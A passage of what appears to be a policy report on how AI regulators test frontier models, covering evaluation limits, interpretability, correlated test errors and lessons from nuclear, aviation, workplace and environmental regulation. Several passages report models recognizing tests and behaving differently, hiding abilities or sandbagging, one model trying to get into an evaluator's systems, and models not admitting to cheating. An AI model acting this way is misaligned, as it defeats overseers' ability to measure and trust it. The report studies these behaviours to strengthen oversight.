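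UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) is a first document, and it says that the network will turn to agents next. But a regulator mostly needs help with what the document does not yet cover. Khan argues that there is no agreed method for evaluating even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

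Models' ability to recognize tests also makes evaluations harder to rely on. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment with an agent in a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent worked out that AISI was running the environment and identified one of its human operators.

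An agent that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, and the agent in the UK AISI experiment wasn't hiding an ability. But when an agent recognizes a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Similarly, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

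*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight depends on the overseer being able to judge the system independently, and that disclosure stops helping once the system can game its own evaluation. The paper compares six existing arrangements for overseeing AI, including UK AISI. The most capable AI systems in the sample were also overseen by some of the youngest and weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether the problem comes from the systems' capability or the institutions' weakness. This matters because a regulator could help strengthen the institutions but can't make the models less capable.

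### Can a test show that a model is safe?

In October 2024 UK AISI said that the science was probably "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system was safe. The institute does not appear to have withdrawn or repeated this statement, and its work in 2026 gives little sign that it has changed its mind. It has found that token limits hid some of the abilities of the models it tested, and that models do not reliably admit to cheating. It has also warned that pressure to work quickly may leave evaluators too little time for the checks they need to be confident in their results.

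The methods have improved over the same period. UK AISI now tests at several token limits and reads far more of the transcripts, which helps it spot software bugs that made a task impossible. But a newer version of Mythos has since completed both of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and UK AISI is building harder simulations with active defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, because the common tests may soon be too easy to show differences between models.

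In August 2026, a Semafor columnist wrote in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that few people expected anyone to be able to certify a model as safe. The columnist compared the present to the early years of aviation, when safety rules developed slowly out of accidents, and noted that critics who fear losing control of AI do not think we can safely learn that way.

Evaluations are still useful to a regulator despite the doubts about certification. If an agent breaks into a simulated network and the transcript shows no cheating, the regulator knows the model has that ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. A rule that requires extra safeguards when a model passes a test of a dangerous ability therefore rests on firmer evidence than a rule that lets a company drop its safeguards when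 the model fails.

This argument has limits. If a law imposes duties only on models that pass the test, it in effect clears every model that fails, whether or not the regulator calls that certification. Requiring maximum safeguards for every model the regulator can't prove safe would also restrict many harmless ones. The regulator has to accept some failed tests as good enough for now, and say how much effort went into the test and when it will reassess the model.

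### Alignment and interpretability

Better alignment or interpretability research could give regulators other grounds for a decision. A regulator might approve a model because its developer trained it well, or because an examination of its internal workings found nothing wrong. Neither field can yet support a fixed rule for approving models on these grounds.

*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, describes experiments on older versions of Claude. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also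 helped.

The study gives some reason for optimism, since it shows that good behaviour can carry over from one kind of situation to another. But a regulator that looks only at the test score can't tell whether a high score came from training that improved the model's behaviour broadly or from training that mostly taught it the test. To find out, the regulator would have to know how the company trained the model, or have audits of its own that the company had never seen. Even then, success in one set of new situations wouldn't guarantee success in the next. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

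Interpretability researchers still disagree about what to look at. A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, each of which produces a number. On the standard view, a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so looking at neurons one by one is not much use, and researchers have built other tools to separate the concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

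The next month, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still serve different concepts at different times. Cammarata's estimate comes from a single model, and larger commercial models may differ.

A legislator who asked for advice in 2025 might reasonably have written a rule around tools for separating mixed neurons. By 2026, that rule would have put one side of an open scientific dispute into law. The same dispute would make it hard to measure interpretability as the Great American AI Act draft defines it. A regulator with a research mandate can study such questions without settling them first, as it would have to do to set a pass mark.

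Interpretability can still be useful to a regulator in the meantime. If an examination of a model's internals finds signs of deception, the regulator has good reason to investigate further, even if the theory behind the examination is disputed. Treating a clean result as a reason to stop investigating would be much riskier.

### How a regulator comes to depend on its own test

Every test has flaws, so a regulator needs to keep looking for them. Method dependence can make this harder, because once a regulator has adopted a test, it has a reason to defend it, companies have a reason to train for it, and researchers may find it harder to get money for work on other tests. The strength of the evidence for these three effects varies a great deal.

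The more decisions a regulator bases on a test, the more it has to lose by admitting that the test is flawed. The admission would reopen those decisions, embarrass the people who approved the test, and help the lawyers of any company the regulator had penalized on the same evidence. Correction could take a long time even if everyone acts in good faith, because the regulator could sincerely conclude that the flaw was minor and needed more study.

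The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this kind of argument about Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, and no outside experts can catch mistakes. The argument is sound as a criticism of the structure of the process, but it includes no example of a mistake that the NSA has made or hidden. Outsiders would have trouble finding one because of the secrecy.

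The best evidence from practice so far suggests that an evaluator can be open about faults in its own methods. UK AISI published its finding that its token limits had understated what models could do, and that progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper with a larger limit. It also disclosed that a setup error had made one cyber test impossible, and that the model had then tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems. But UK AISI is not a regulator, so these corrections did not overturn any legal decisions. It is not yet known whether a regulator would be as open after relying on a faulty test.

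There is more evidence that training a model for a test can make the test less reliable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, researchers did this deliberately, and the test score improved without any gain on separate audits. For *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations or in comparable safety fields, and concluded that companies could easily game existing tests by training on the test material or choosing which tests to use. Neither source shows that a company has trained a model to beat a particular government test.

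Keeping test questions secret reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A company can't train on questions it has never seen, but Executive Order 14409 lets the government share its assessments with developers. A developer that submitted several versions of a model and got a score for each could learn what raised the score without seeing the questions. This could happen unintentionally, because engineers normally keep changes that improve results, including government scores.

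The claim that an official test deprives competing methods of funding is so far only an argument. It is plausible because companies will pay for work on a test they have to pass, and researchers need grants. There is some evidence of a milder effect that comes from convenience. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate scoring can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score easily, even when something else matters more. The reuse that Bean and colleagues found is probably also largely due to convenience. Showing an effect on funding would require comparing grants for competing methods before and after a regulator adopted one of them, and there does not seem to be such a study for AI.

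A regulator with no methods of its own would avoid all three problems, but it would depend on the companies' tests instead. The better response to method dependence is to use several methods that fail in different ways, though this is harder than it sounds.

### When two tests share a blind spot

A second test adds more safety when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A simple example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect.

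Suppose that a regulator has two tests and acts if either one finds a danger. Let *p* be the probability that a test misses a danger that is really there, and suppose that it is 20%, or 0.2, for both. Let *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the two tests' misses. If *ρ* is 0, a miss by one test says nothing about whether the other will miss too. If *ρ* is 1, both tests miss exactly the same dangers. The probability that both miss is then

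*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first part, *p*², is the probability that both tests would miss if their errors were independent. Here it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The second part, *ρp*(1 − *p*), is the extra risk from shared errors. The variance of each test's misses is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and *ρ* is the share of that variance the tests have in common. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%.

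If a second test has a different miss rate, *q*, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the probability that both miss a danger is *p* × *q*. With *p* at 20% and *q* at 40%, this is 8%.

| Second test | Correlation with the first | How often it misses a danger the first has missed | Dangers that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% | 0 | 20% | 4 |
| Misses 20% | 0.5 | 60% | 12 |
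| Misses 20% | 1 | 100% | 20 |
| Misses 40% | 0 | 40% | 8 |

Used alone, the independent test that misses 40% of dangers misses twice as many as the others, but it is a better second check than a test that misses 20% and has a correlation of 0.5 with the first. An independent test would have to miss more than 60% of dangers before the correlated test became the better choice. A test identical to the first would catch no additional dangers, however good it is.

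Tests share errors when they have the same token limit, borrow questions from the same benchmark or run on the same software. Two government institutes that run the same test on the same model can catch each other's mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a bug in one institute's system, but not a flaw in the test's design. NAAIMES recommends a wide variety of questions so that quirks shared by many questions have less effect on the result, and the same reasoning applies to using a variety of tests.

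Models that recognize tests are the most worrying source of shared error. A model that hid an ability whenever it detected a test could fool two teams using completely different tasks, because both would be watching its behaviour. Examining the model's activations might fail for different reasons. A regulator could therefore have good reason to fund an interpretability method that is clearly worse than its best behavioural test, provided the two make different errors.

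This conflicts with the international network's sensible aim of having institutes evaluate models in similar ways so that they can compare results. Shared methods also save money and spread good practice, which is partly why UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. But the more similar the institutes' methods are, the less evidence a second institute's agreement provides. The institutes could reasonably standardize how they report results, including token limits and the number of attempts, while keeping some of their tests different.

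Independent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, using two identical tests flags 10% of them, while using two independent tests flags 19%. Companies would have some grounds to object, and the regulator would need time and staff to investigate the extra cases.

If the regulator instead acts only when both tests find a danger, two independent tests that each miss 20% of dangers would together miss 36 out of 100. Correlation between the tests would reduce that number, to 28 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 20 if they missed the same dangers. A regulator might still use this rule because testing everything thoroughly is expensive. In 2024 UK AISI described a pilot system in which quick automated tests came first and concerning results led to slower tests by experts. However good the experts are, they never see a danger that the quick tests missed.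 The institute listed as an open scientific question how far quick tests can stand in for thorough ones. A regulator could reduce the risk by also sending a random sample of apparently harmless models for thorough testing.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *ρ* for real tests of dangerous abilities. It is hard to measure because a regulator rarely learns which dangers it missed. One way to measure it would be to train small models in a secure laboratory to hide an ability, then record which methods find it. In December 2025 UK AISI published results from testing ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Researchers usually run such experiments to find which method works best, but the same data could show which methods fail together.

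## How have nuclear, workplace, aviation and environmental regulators handled the same problem?

Older safety regulators have tried most of the options for where their researchers work: inside the regulator, in another agency, in an independent institute and in the regulated company. All of these arrangements left some form of dependence, and governments changed all five arrangements compared here in 2025 or 2026.

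| Case | Who did the research | Who decided | Who reviewed the work | Change in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | The regulator's research office, often through government laboratories | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The committee stopped reviewing the research |
| US workplaces | NIOSH, in the health department | OSHA, in the labor department | Courts, when someone challenged a rule | The health department sent layoff notices to most NIOSH staff |
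| French nuclear power | IRSN, a public institute | ASN, the regulator | Expert panels and a parliamentary office | IRSN and ASN merged |
| US aviation | Mostly the manufacturer | Federal Aviation Administration, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Investigators and Congress, after two crashes | The agency handed some approvals back to Boeing |
| US environment | The agency's research office | The agency's rule-writing offices | National Academies and other outside scientists | The agency closed its research office |

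### US nuclear power: a research office by law

The US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated nuclear power and encouraged its use, as the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010) recounts. The division that developed new reactors also managed the safety research. In the early 1970s, articles in *Science* alleged that this division had diverted money from research on the safety of ordinary reactors to speed up work on the breeder, a new type. The division had also reportedly forbidden its safety researchers to talk directly to the commission's regulatory staff. The regulators needed those researchers because the commission was then holding hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident.

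The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The Act also created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC, so a regulator that can refuse a licence also has a full research mandate.

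The office may do or pay for only the research that the commissioners consider necessary for licensing and related work. A provision on transferring staff describes the purpose as "confirmatory assessment", and the other agency became responsible for developing better reactors. For example, if a company applying for a licence uses a computer model to predict how hot its fuel would get in an accident, the NRC can simulate the same accident with its own model and compare the results.

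The Act also separates the researchers from the people who grant licences. The licensing office can recommend research but doesn't control it. The research director may report directly to the commissioners, so researchers can raise findings that licensing officials would find inconvenient without going through those officials.

Every other federal agency must supply the research services the NRC asks for, at the NRC's expense, and must help it acquire expertise by giving it information and physical access to facilities. The FRONTIER Act has no similar requirement.

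### The laboratories that served both sides

The 1974 split moved regulatory decisions away from the promoters of nuclear power, but much of the equipment and experience stayed with the promoters, in what are now the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the NRC became a customer of those laboratories. In July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with them, worth about $365 million, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). The NRC's research office held 119 of these agreements.

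Private and other non-government contractors run the laboratories, which can also work for companies that the NRC regulates. A laboratory might therefore be advising both the NRC and a reactor owner on the same technical question. NRC staff must check for such conflicts before they order work from a laboratory. Federal law still allows the NRC to proceed when a conflict cannot be mitigated, if there is "adequate justification", according to Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017).

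The auditors checked a random sample of 37 agreements and concluded that the NRC was following its conflict rules. Six files showed a potential conflict, and three of those had a waiver. The NRC did less well at considering alternatives. Project managers were supposed to explain why they had chosen a government laboratory over a commercial firm, but 20 of the 38 explanations were unconvincing, and 32 did not show that anyone had considered what a firm could do.

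This audit examined paperwork, so it can't show whether any laboratory skewed its results to please the Department of Energy or a reactor company.

An earlier study suggests that the NRC often had few alternatives to the Department of Energy's laboratories. In the late 1990s the NRC was considering whether to regulate the Department's own facilities, which would have given the laboratories a conflict of interest in many more fields. *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Travers, 1999) reports that NRC staff advertised for replacements in 28 technical areas, and 72 companies and universities replied. In four areas, including fuel behaviour and digital control systems, none of them could do the work. In seven more, all those that could do it also had a potential conflict, usually because of past work for reactor owners or for the NRC.

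So in 11 of the 28 areas, the NRC could not count on finding a supplier without a potential conflict. Travers expected closer inspection to clear some of the suppliers, and thought waivers would deal with most of the rest. The NRC also had a research centre that worked on nuclear waste, and had sent it one job on spent fuel after finding a significant conflict at the laboratory first proposed. But the centre's charter limited what it could take on.

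The NRC is relying more on the promoters' evidence. In October 2026 it finalized a rule letting applicants for commercial licences reuse analysis and test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Critics feared the rule could let applicants bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still do its own review of every application and its safety standards had not changed.

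Using good data twice is fine, but the NRC's ability to review it independently depends on its staff. The agency has been losing people faster than usual, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The research office has survived, and the NRC says a 2026 reorganization also puts it in charge of the agency's technical training.

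### The committee that reviewed the research

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, has been legally required since 1957 to advise on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the committee as independent of the agency's staff. It reports to the commissioners, who appoint its members and decide whether to take its advice. Most of its meetings are open to the public.

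A letter from July 2025 shows what such a committee can add. X-energy, a company developing a new kind of reactor, had proposed a method for estimating how much radioactive material would escape in an accident. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report* (2025), the committee accepted the method as reasonable and told the staff to issue their evaluation. But it warned that models of fuel made from one uranium compound did not adequately describe newer fuel made from another. It suggested a second approach, based more closely on the failures recorded in tests of the newer fuel.

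The committee also reviewed the NRC's own safety research every three years. Its last review, in March 2025, covered 11 projects. Tappert (2025) replied for the research office on 1 May in *Triennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program*, thanking the committee for its "valued, independent perspective" and saying the office looked forward to future reviews.

Three weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 (White House, 2025), which directs the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The commissioners decided that the minimum covered new reactors and proposed safety standards. By July the committee was reviewing research only when the commissioners told it to, and it no longer started reviews on its own initiative.

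The NRC published the change as a formal rule on 17 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule also removes the committee's power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The commissioners can still ask for a particular study.

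Before the order, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which wants advanced reactors licensed faster, had already recommended that the committee concentrate on new and safety-significant questions and hold fewer duplicate meetings. Nine people can't look closely at everything, and a routine licence renewal may not need their review. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In a letter of March 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) said that it had "embraced" the new focus, but the commissioners appoint its members, which would make it awkward for the committee to say otherwise.

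Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the committee's July 2025 meeting that he viewed the order with "great dismay". He objected to the artificial deadlines for reviewing difficult new designs. For one reactor, the committee had already squeezed seven planned meetings into three. He also objected that the committee would now discuss draft safety rules with NRC staff in private, after about 50 years of doing so in public.

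The efficiency argument is much stronger for licence renewals than for the research reviews, which came only once every three years. The NRC expects to save a total of $16.1 million from the whole rule, or less than $400,000 a year on its annualized estimates. In return, it gives up the only committee review that looked directly at the agency's own science. There is no sign yet that the research has got worse, but one would be surprising this early, since the next review was not due until 2028.

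### US workplace safety: researchers in another department

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 put research and enforcement in separate departments. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), now part of the health department, studies hazards and recommends exposure limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Department of Labor, writes the rules, inspects workplaces and fines employers. OSHA must consider NIOSH's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

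Like an AI safety institute, NIOSH can't fine anyone, but it has a right of entry that the AI institutes lack. If workers or an employer ask for an investigation, it can enter the workplace, take measurements and examine records. In 2000 Missouri's health department asked NIOSH for help with a rare and serious lung disease among former workers at a microwave popcorn factory. NIOSH linked the disease to vapours from the butter flavouring, especially the chemical diacetyl. The flavouring companies had little reason to do this research themselves.

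OSHA never set a limit for diacetyl. It did eventually follow NIOSH's advice on silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer. In 1974, NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and OSHA adopted that limit in 2016.

The split is not to blame for all of that. OSHA must be able to show a court that a hazard poses a significant risk and that industry can meet the new limit. In 1989 it tried to update the limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, and in 1992 an appeals court threw out the whole rule. Researchers inside OSHA would have faced the same courts. They might have pushed their colleagues harder, or learned to recommend only what the agency's lawyers thought they could defend.

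The separation at least let anyone compare NIOSH's recommended limit with OSHA's legal one and see that the government's scientists wanted a stricter rule. If one agency had done both the research and the rulemaking, it might have published only the legal limit.

A regulator that relies on a separate institute for its tests can also lose them when another department cuts that institute. In April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, and later withdrew many of them. NIOSH certifies respirators, including N95 masks, and OSHA's rules generally require employers to use certified models. The health department's cuts would therefore have also damaged another department's rules.

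### France: merging the experts with the regulator

France kept its nuclear experts separate from its regulator for two decades, then merged the two. Many of the experts had worked inside the French Atomic Energy Commission, which develops reactors and runs some itself. In the early 2000s the government moved them into a separate public institute, the IRSN, which did research and gave technical opinions, while a much smaller authority, the ASN, made the decisions. The IRSN published its opinions, so anyone could see when the ASN departed from them.

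In February 2023 the government announced that it wanted to merge the two. Parliament rejected a first attempt that spring but passed a law in May 2024, and the combined authority, the ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025. It is now a regulator with about 2,000 staff and its own large research operation.

Supporters said the old system was slow because questions and answers had to go back and forth between two organizations, just as France was planning a new generation of reactors. They also argued that scarce specialists would be more useful in one place, and pointed to the American NRC as proof that a regulator could have its own experts. That comparison was fair but incomplete, because in 2024 the NRC still had an outside committee reviewing its research.

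Opponents, including many of the institute's staff, worried more about the regulator than about the companies. An expert in a separate institute can say publicly that a reactor part needs more study, but if that expert works for the authority that must soon make the decision, the public may not hear of the doubt. Opponents also thought it rash to reorganize just before a heavy load of new applications.

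The law partly accommodates them. The ASNR must distinguish between the people who assess a case and those who prepare the decision, and must publish its expert assessments. The effect of these requirements depends largely on the authority's internal rules, including when it publishes an assessment. Outsiders need to see the assessment before the decision to use it to influence the outcome, since they can do little more than object if both are published on the same day.

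The merger happened less than two years ago, which is too recent to judge its effect on safety, because that depends on decisions about plants that will run for decades. The frequency with which published assessments disagree with the decisions would be an earlier sign. If the disagreements disappeared, either the experts and decision-makers would have begun to understand each other better or the experts would have begun to censor themselves, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

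### The Boeing 737 MAX: approval by the company's own engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. American law lets it authorize people outside the agency to do some of the checking. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of employees, paid by the company, who approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than any official could.

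Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing first designed the software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the control surface on the tail about four times as far.

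A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments. The agency had left much of the work to Boeing's unit and did not understand the software well enough to judge it independently. Some of its engineers had assessed an early version and did not know how much the software had changed since.

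Part of this was deception. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. There was also pressure inside the company. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees with delegated powers perceived potential undue pressure.

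But the most useful finding for AI regulators concerns an honest mistake in method. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would react if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't, and had assumed that they would respond quickly and correctly. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed out that the tests had left out the other effects of a failed sensor, such as the confusing set of alarms that crews faced in the real accidents. More honest employees at Boeing would not have fixed this, because the FAA's own guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions about pilots, and an FAA engineer who followed it carefully could have missed the problem too.

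Congress tightened the FAA's delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Congress kept delegation because nobody had a realistic plan for replacing so many specialists.

The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each finished 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The certificates concern how well Boeing builds each aircraft, which is much easier to judge than whether to approve a new design. Still, alternating weeks is a sensible way to hand back a power, because the FAA can compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's employees.

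### US environment: good reviews and a closed office

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept its scientists in-house but separate from the offices that wrote its rules. Its Office of Research and Development ran a programme that assessed how toxic individual chemicals were. The assessments were not legally binding, but the rule-writing offices and many states used them to set limits, so chemical companies followed them closely.

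The EPA's assessment of formaldehyde shows how outside review can both help and cause problems. The agency published a draft in 2010, and the National Academies reviewed it the next year. Their committee agreed with some of the conclusions, but criticized how the agency had chosen and weighed studies and said the draft had not adequately supported its claim about leukaemia. The committee had seen similar problems in other EPA assessments and suggested how to fix them across the programme.

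The EPA changed its methods. In 2023 a new National Academies committee reviewed a new draft and found the main conclusions well supported, including the one on leukaemia. The earlier criticism had come from scientists with no stake in the old methods and was specific enough to act on, and the same institution reviewed the new draft.

The EPA finished its formaldehyde assessment in 2024, 14 years after the first draft, and the chemical remained in wide use throughout. The review accounts for only part of that time, since the agency's leaders also shelved the work for several years during President Trump's first term. But a senator had pressed for the review by holding up a nomination, and critics suspected that the purpose was delay.

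In July 2025 the EPA announced it was closing the research office, which had about 1,500 staff. It moved some of them to the offices that write rules and others to a new science office under the agency's head. The EPA said this would bring research closer to its legal duties. That could happen, for the reasons French ministers gave for their merger. But scientists now answer more directly to the people whose rules their results can complicate. In December 2025 the agency's chemicals office proposed a new calculation for formaldehyde that departed from the 2024 assessment and would accept higher exposures. The proposal may have scientific merit, but it came after the closure of the research office, which could best have argued against it.

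### Which lessons carry over to AI

The NRC's experience with its laboratories suggests that moving regulation into a new agency won't by itself prevent dependence on companies, because experts and equipment don't automatically move with it. The problem would be worse in AI. The NRC could at least use government laboratories, but the most capable AI models, and many of the people who understand them best, are in a handful of companies. When the NRC looked for other suppliers, 72 organizations replied, but an AI regulator would find far fewer able to examine the inside of a frontier model.

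The problem with Boeing's software applies almost directly to AI. The FAA's engineers assessed one version and Boeing shipped another, and AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft makers do. A law that delegates testing therefore has to specify which changes the developer must report and who assesses the system as a whole. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors would be more independent than Boeing's unit because they could not be the developer's own employees, but they could still share the developer's assumptions.

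As with the FDA, a legal mandate did little to protect NIOSH, which nearly lost most of its staff. The reactor committee kept only the work that the commissioners thought the law required, so it lost its review of the NRC's research. If Congress wants outsiders to check an AI regulator's science, it should probably require this by statute rather than leave it to the regulator's discretion.

Other parts of this experience apply poorly to AI. Uranium fuel of a given kind behaves the same way in 2026 as it did in 1996, so the NRC can use decades of measurements to check a new company's claims. AI has no equivalent settled physics, and a careful experiment on one model may reveal little about its successor. AI regulators therefore can't separate confirmatory research from open-ended science as cleanly as the 1974 Act did. To check a developer's claim that its model isn't hiding an ability, a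 regulator may first have to help invent a way to test it.

The "novel or noteworthy" test would also work poorly for frontier models. It saves time with reactors because many applications resemble earlier ones, but almost every frontier model is new in some way that matters. A review committee with the same instructions would have to review nearly all of them or let the regulator decide which ones the committee could skip.

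The choice between separate and combined bodies depends most on the pace of change. The 42-year gap between the silica recommendation and the rule was bad for people who breathed the dust, but the recommendation was still correct at the end. If another agency took even two years to act on an AI evaluation, the models it described would probably no longer be in use. This favours putting researchers close to the decision-makers, as France has now done, even though that makes it easier for the regulator to pressure them. Aviation regulators could also learn from one accident how to prevent the next, but AI regulators can't count on being able to do that for the worst risks that AI laws are meant to cover.

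## Who checks the regulator's own findings?

On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five senators complained that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The department and the company settled the matter in private, and the last restrictions ended on 30 June.

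The department may have been right to act, but outsiders could not judge the finding behind the order. A mistaken finding can do just as much harm by clearing a dangerous model, and in that case the developer has no reason to complain. Even an accurate finding can serve a political aim if officials test only foreign products or publish only the results they like.

### Peer review in the United States

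American agencies already have rules for checking the science they publish. Under the Information Quality Act, a provision Congress passed in 2000, the White House budget office issued guidelines in 2002. When a scientific finding is likely to affect important policies or business decisions, the agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the result. Anyone affected by an error can ask for a correction and appeal if the agency refuses, but they usually can't go to court. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed a trade group's case over government statements about salt and blood pressure because the act gave nobody a legal right to accurate information.

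The budget office added rules on peer review in 2004. Before an agency publishes an influential study, specialists who did not work on it must review it. For the most consequential assessments, the reviewers should normally come from outside the agency. Reviewers can catch weak statistics or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. The rules exempt national security, urgent safety warnings and most decisions about individual permits, which together cover much of what an AI regulator would do.

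In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "gold standard science", which requires federal science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review, among other things. Few scientists would object to those requirements, but thousands protested against how they would be enforced. The order puts a senior appointee chosen by each agency's head in charge of alleged violations, and the scientists feared that political appointees would "correct" findings they disliked. A year later the same administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. This was a more immediate problem for CAISI, because outsiders can't reproduce findings they can't read.

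### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel, with up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. Members must be independent of every AI developer, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the office can then investigate.

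The panel is therefore well placed to catch a danger that the AI Office has missed. But the panel has no general duty to review the office's evaluations, and the Act asks it to help develop the methods they use. If one of those methods proved faulty, some of the best-qualified critics in Europe would have helped design it. The Commission also selects the panel's members, much as the US nuclear commissioners appoint the reactor safeguards committee.

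The conflict rules are strict as written, but they exclude the people who work with frontier models every day. They may also miss weaker ties, such as an academic's need for a company's goodwill to get access to its next model. The panel has little track record so far. Its alerts could not lead to binding measures until August 2026, and it does not seem to have published an alert since.

### What judges will and won't examine

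American courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself, but judges are much more reluctant to question its science. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted an assumption by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the safety of long-term waste storage, and said that a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Almost any finding about a frontier model would fit that description. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, but it did not end deference on technical facts. A court could therefore reject an AI regulator's definition of "catastrophic risk" and still defer to its finding that a particular model poses such a risk.

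Some judges look harder. Also in 1983, a federal appeals court threw out the Consumer Product Safety Commission's ban on foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had to meet a stricter legal standard than most agencies. It had estimated the cancer risk largely from one study of rats, which the court thought too small for a precise estimate. It had also measured the gas in homes that were not a random sample. A judge with the same attitude would question evidence that a model completed a cyberattack in 3 out of 10 attempts. But such scrutiny can also remove a justified rule. In 2004, the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in humans.

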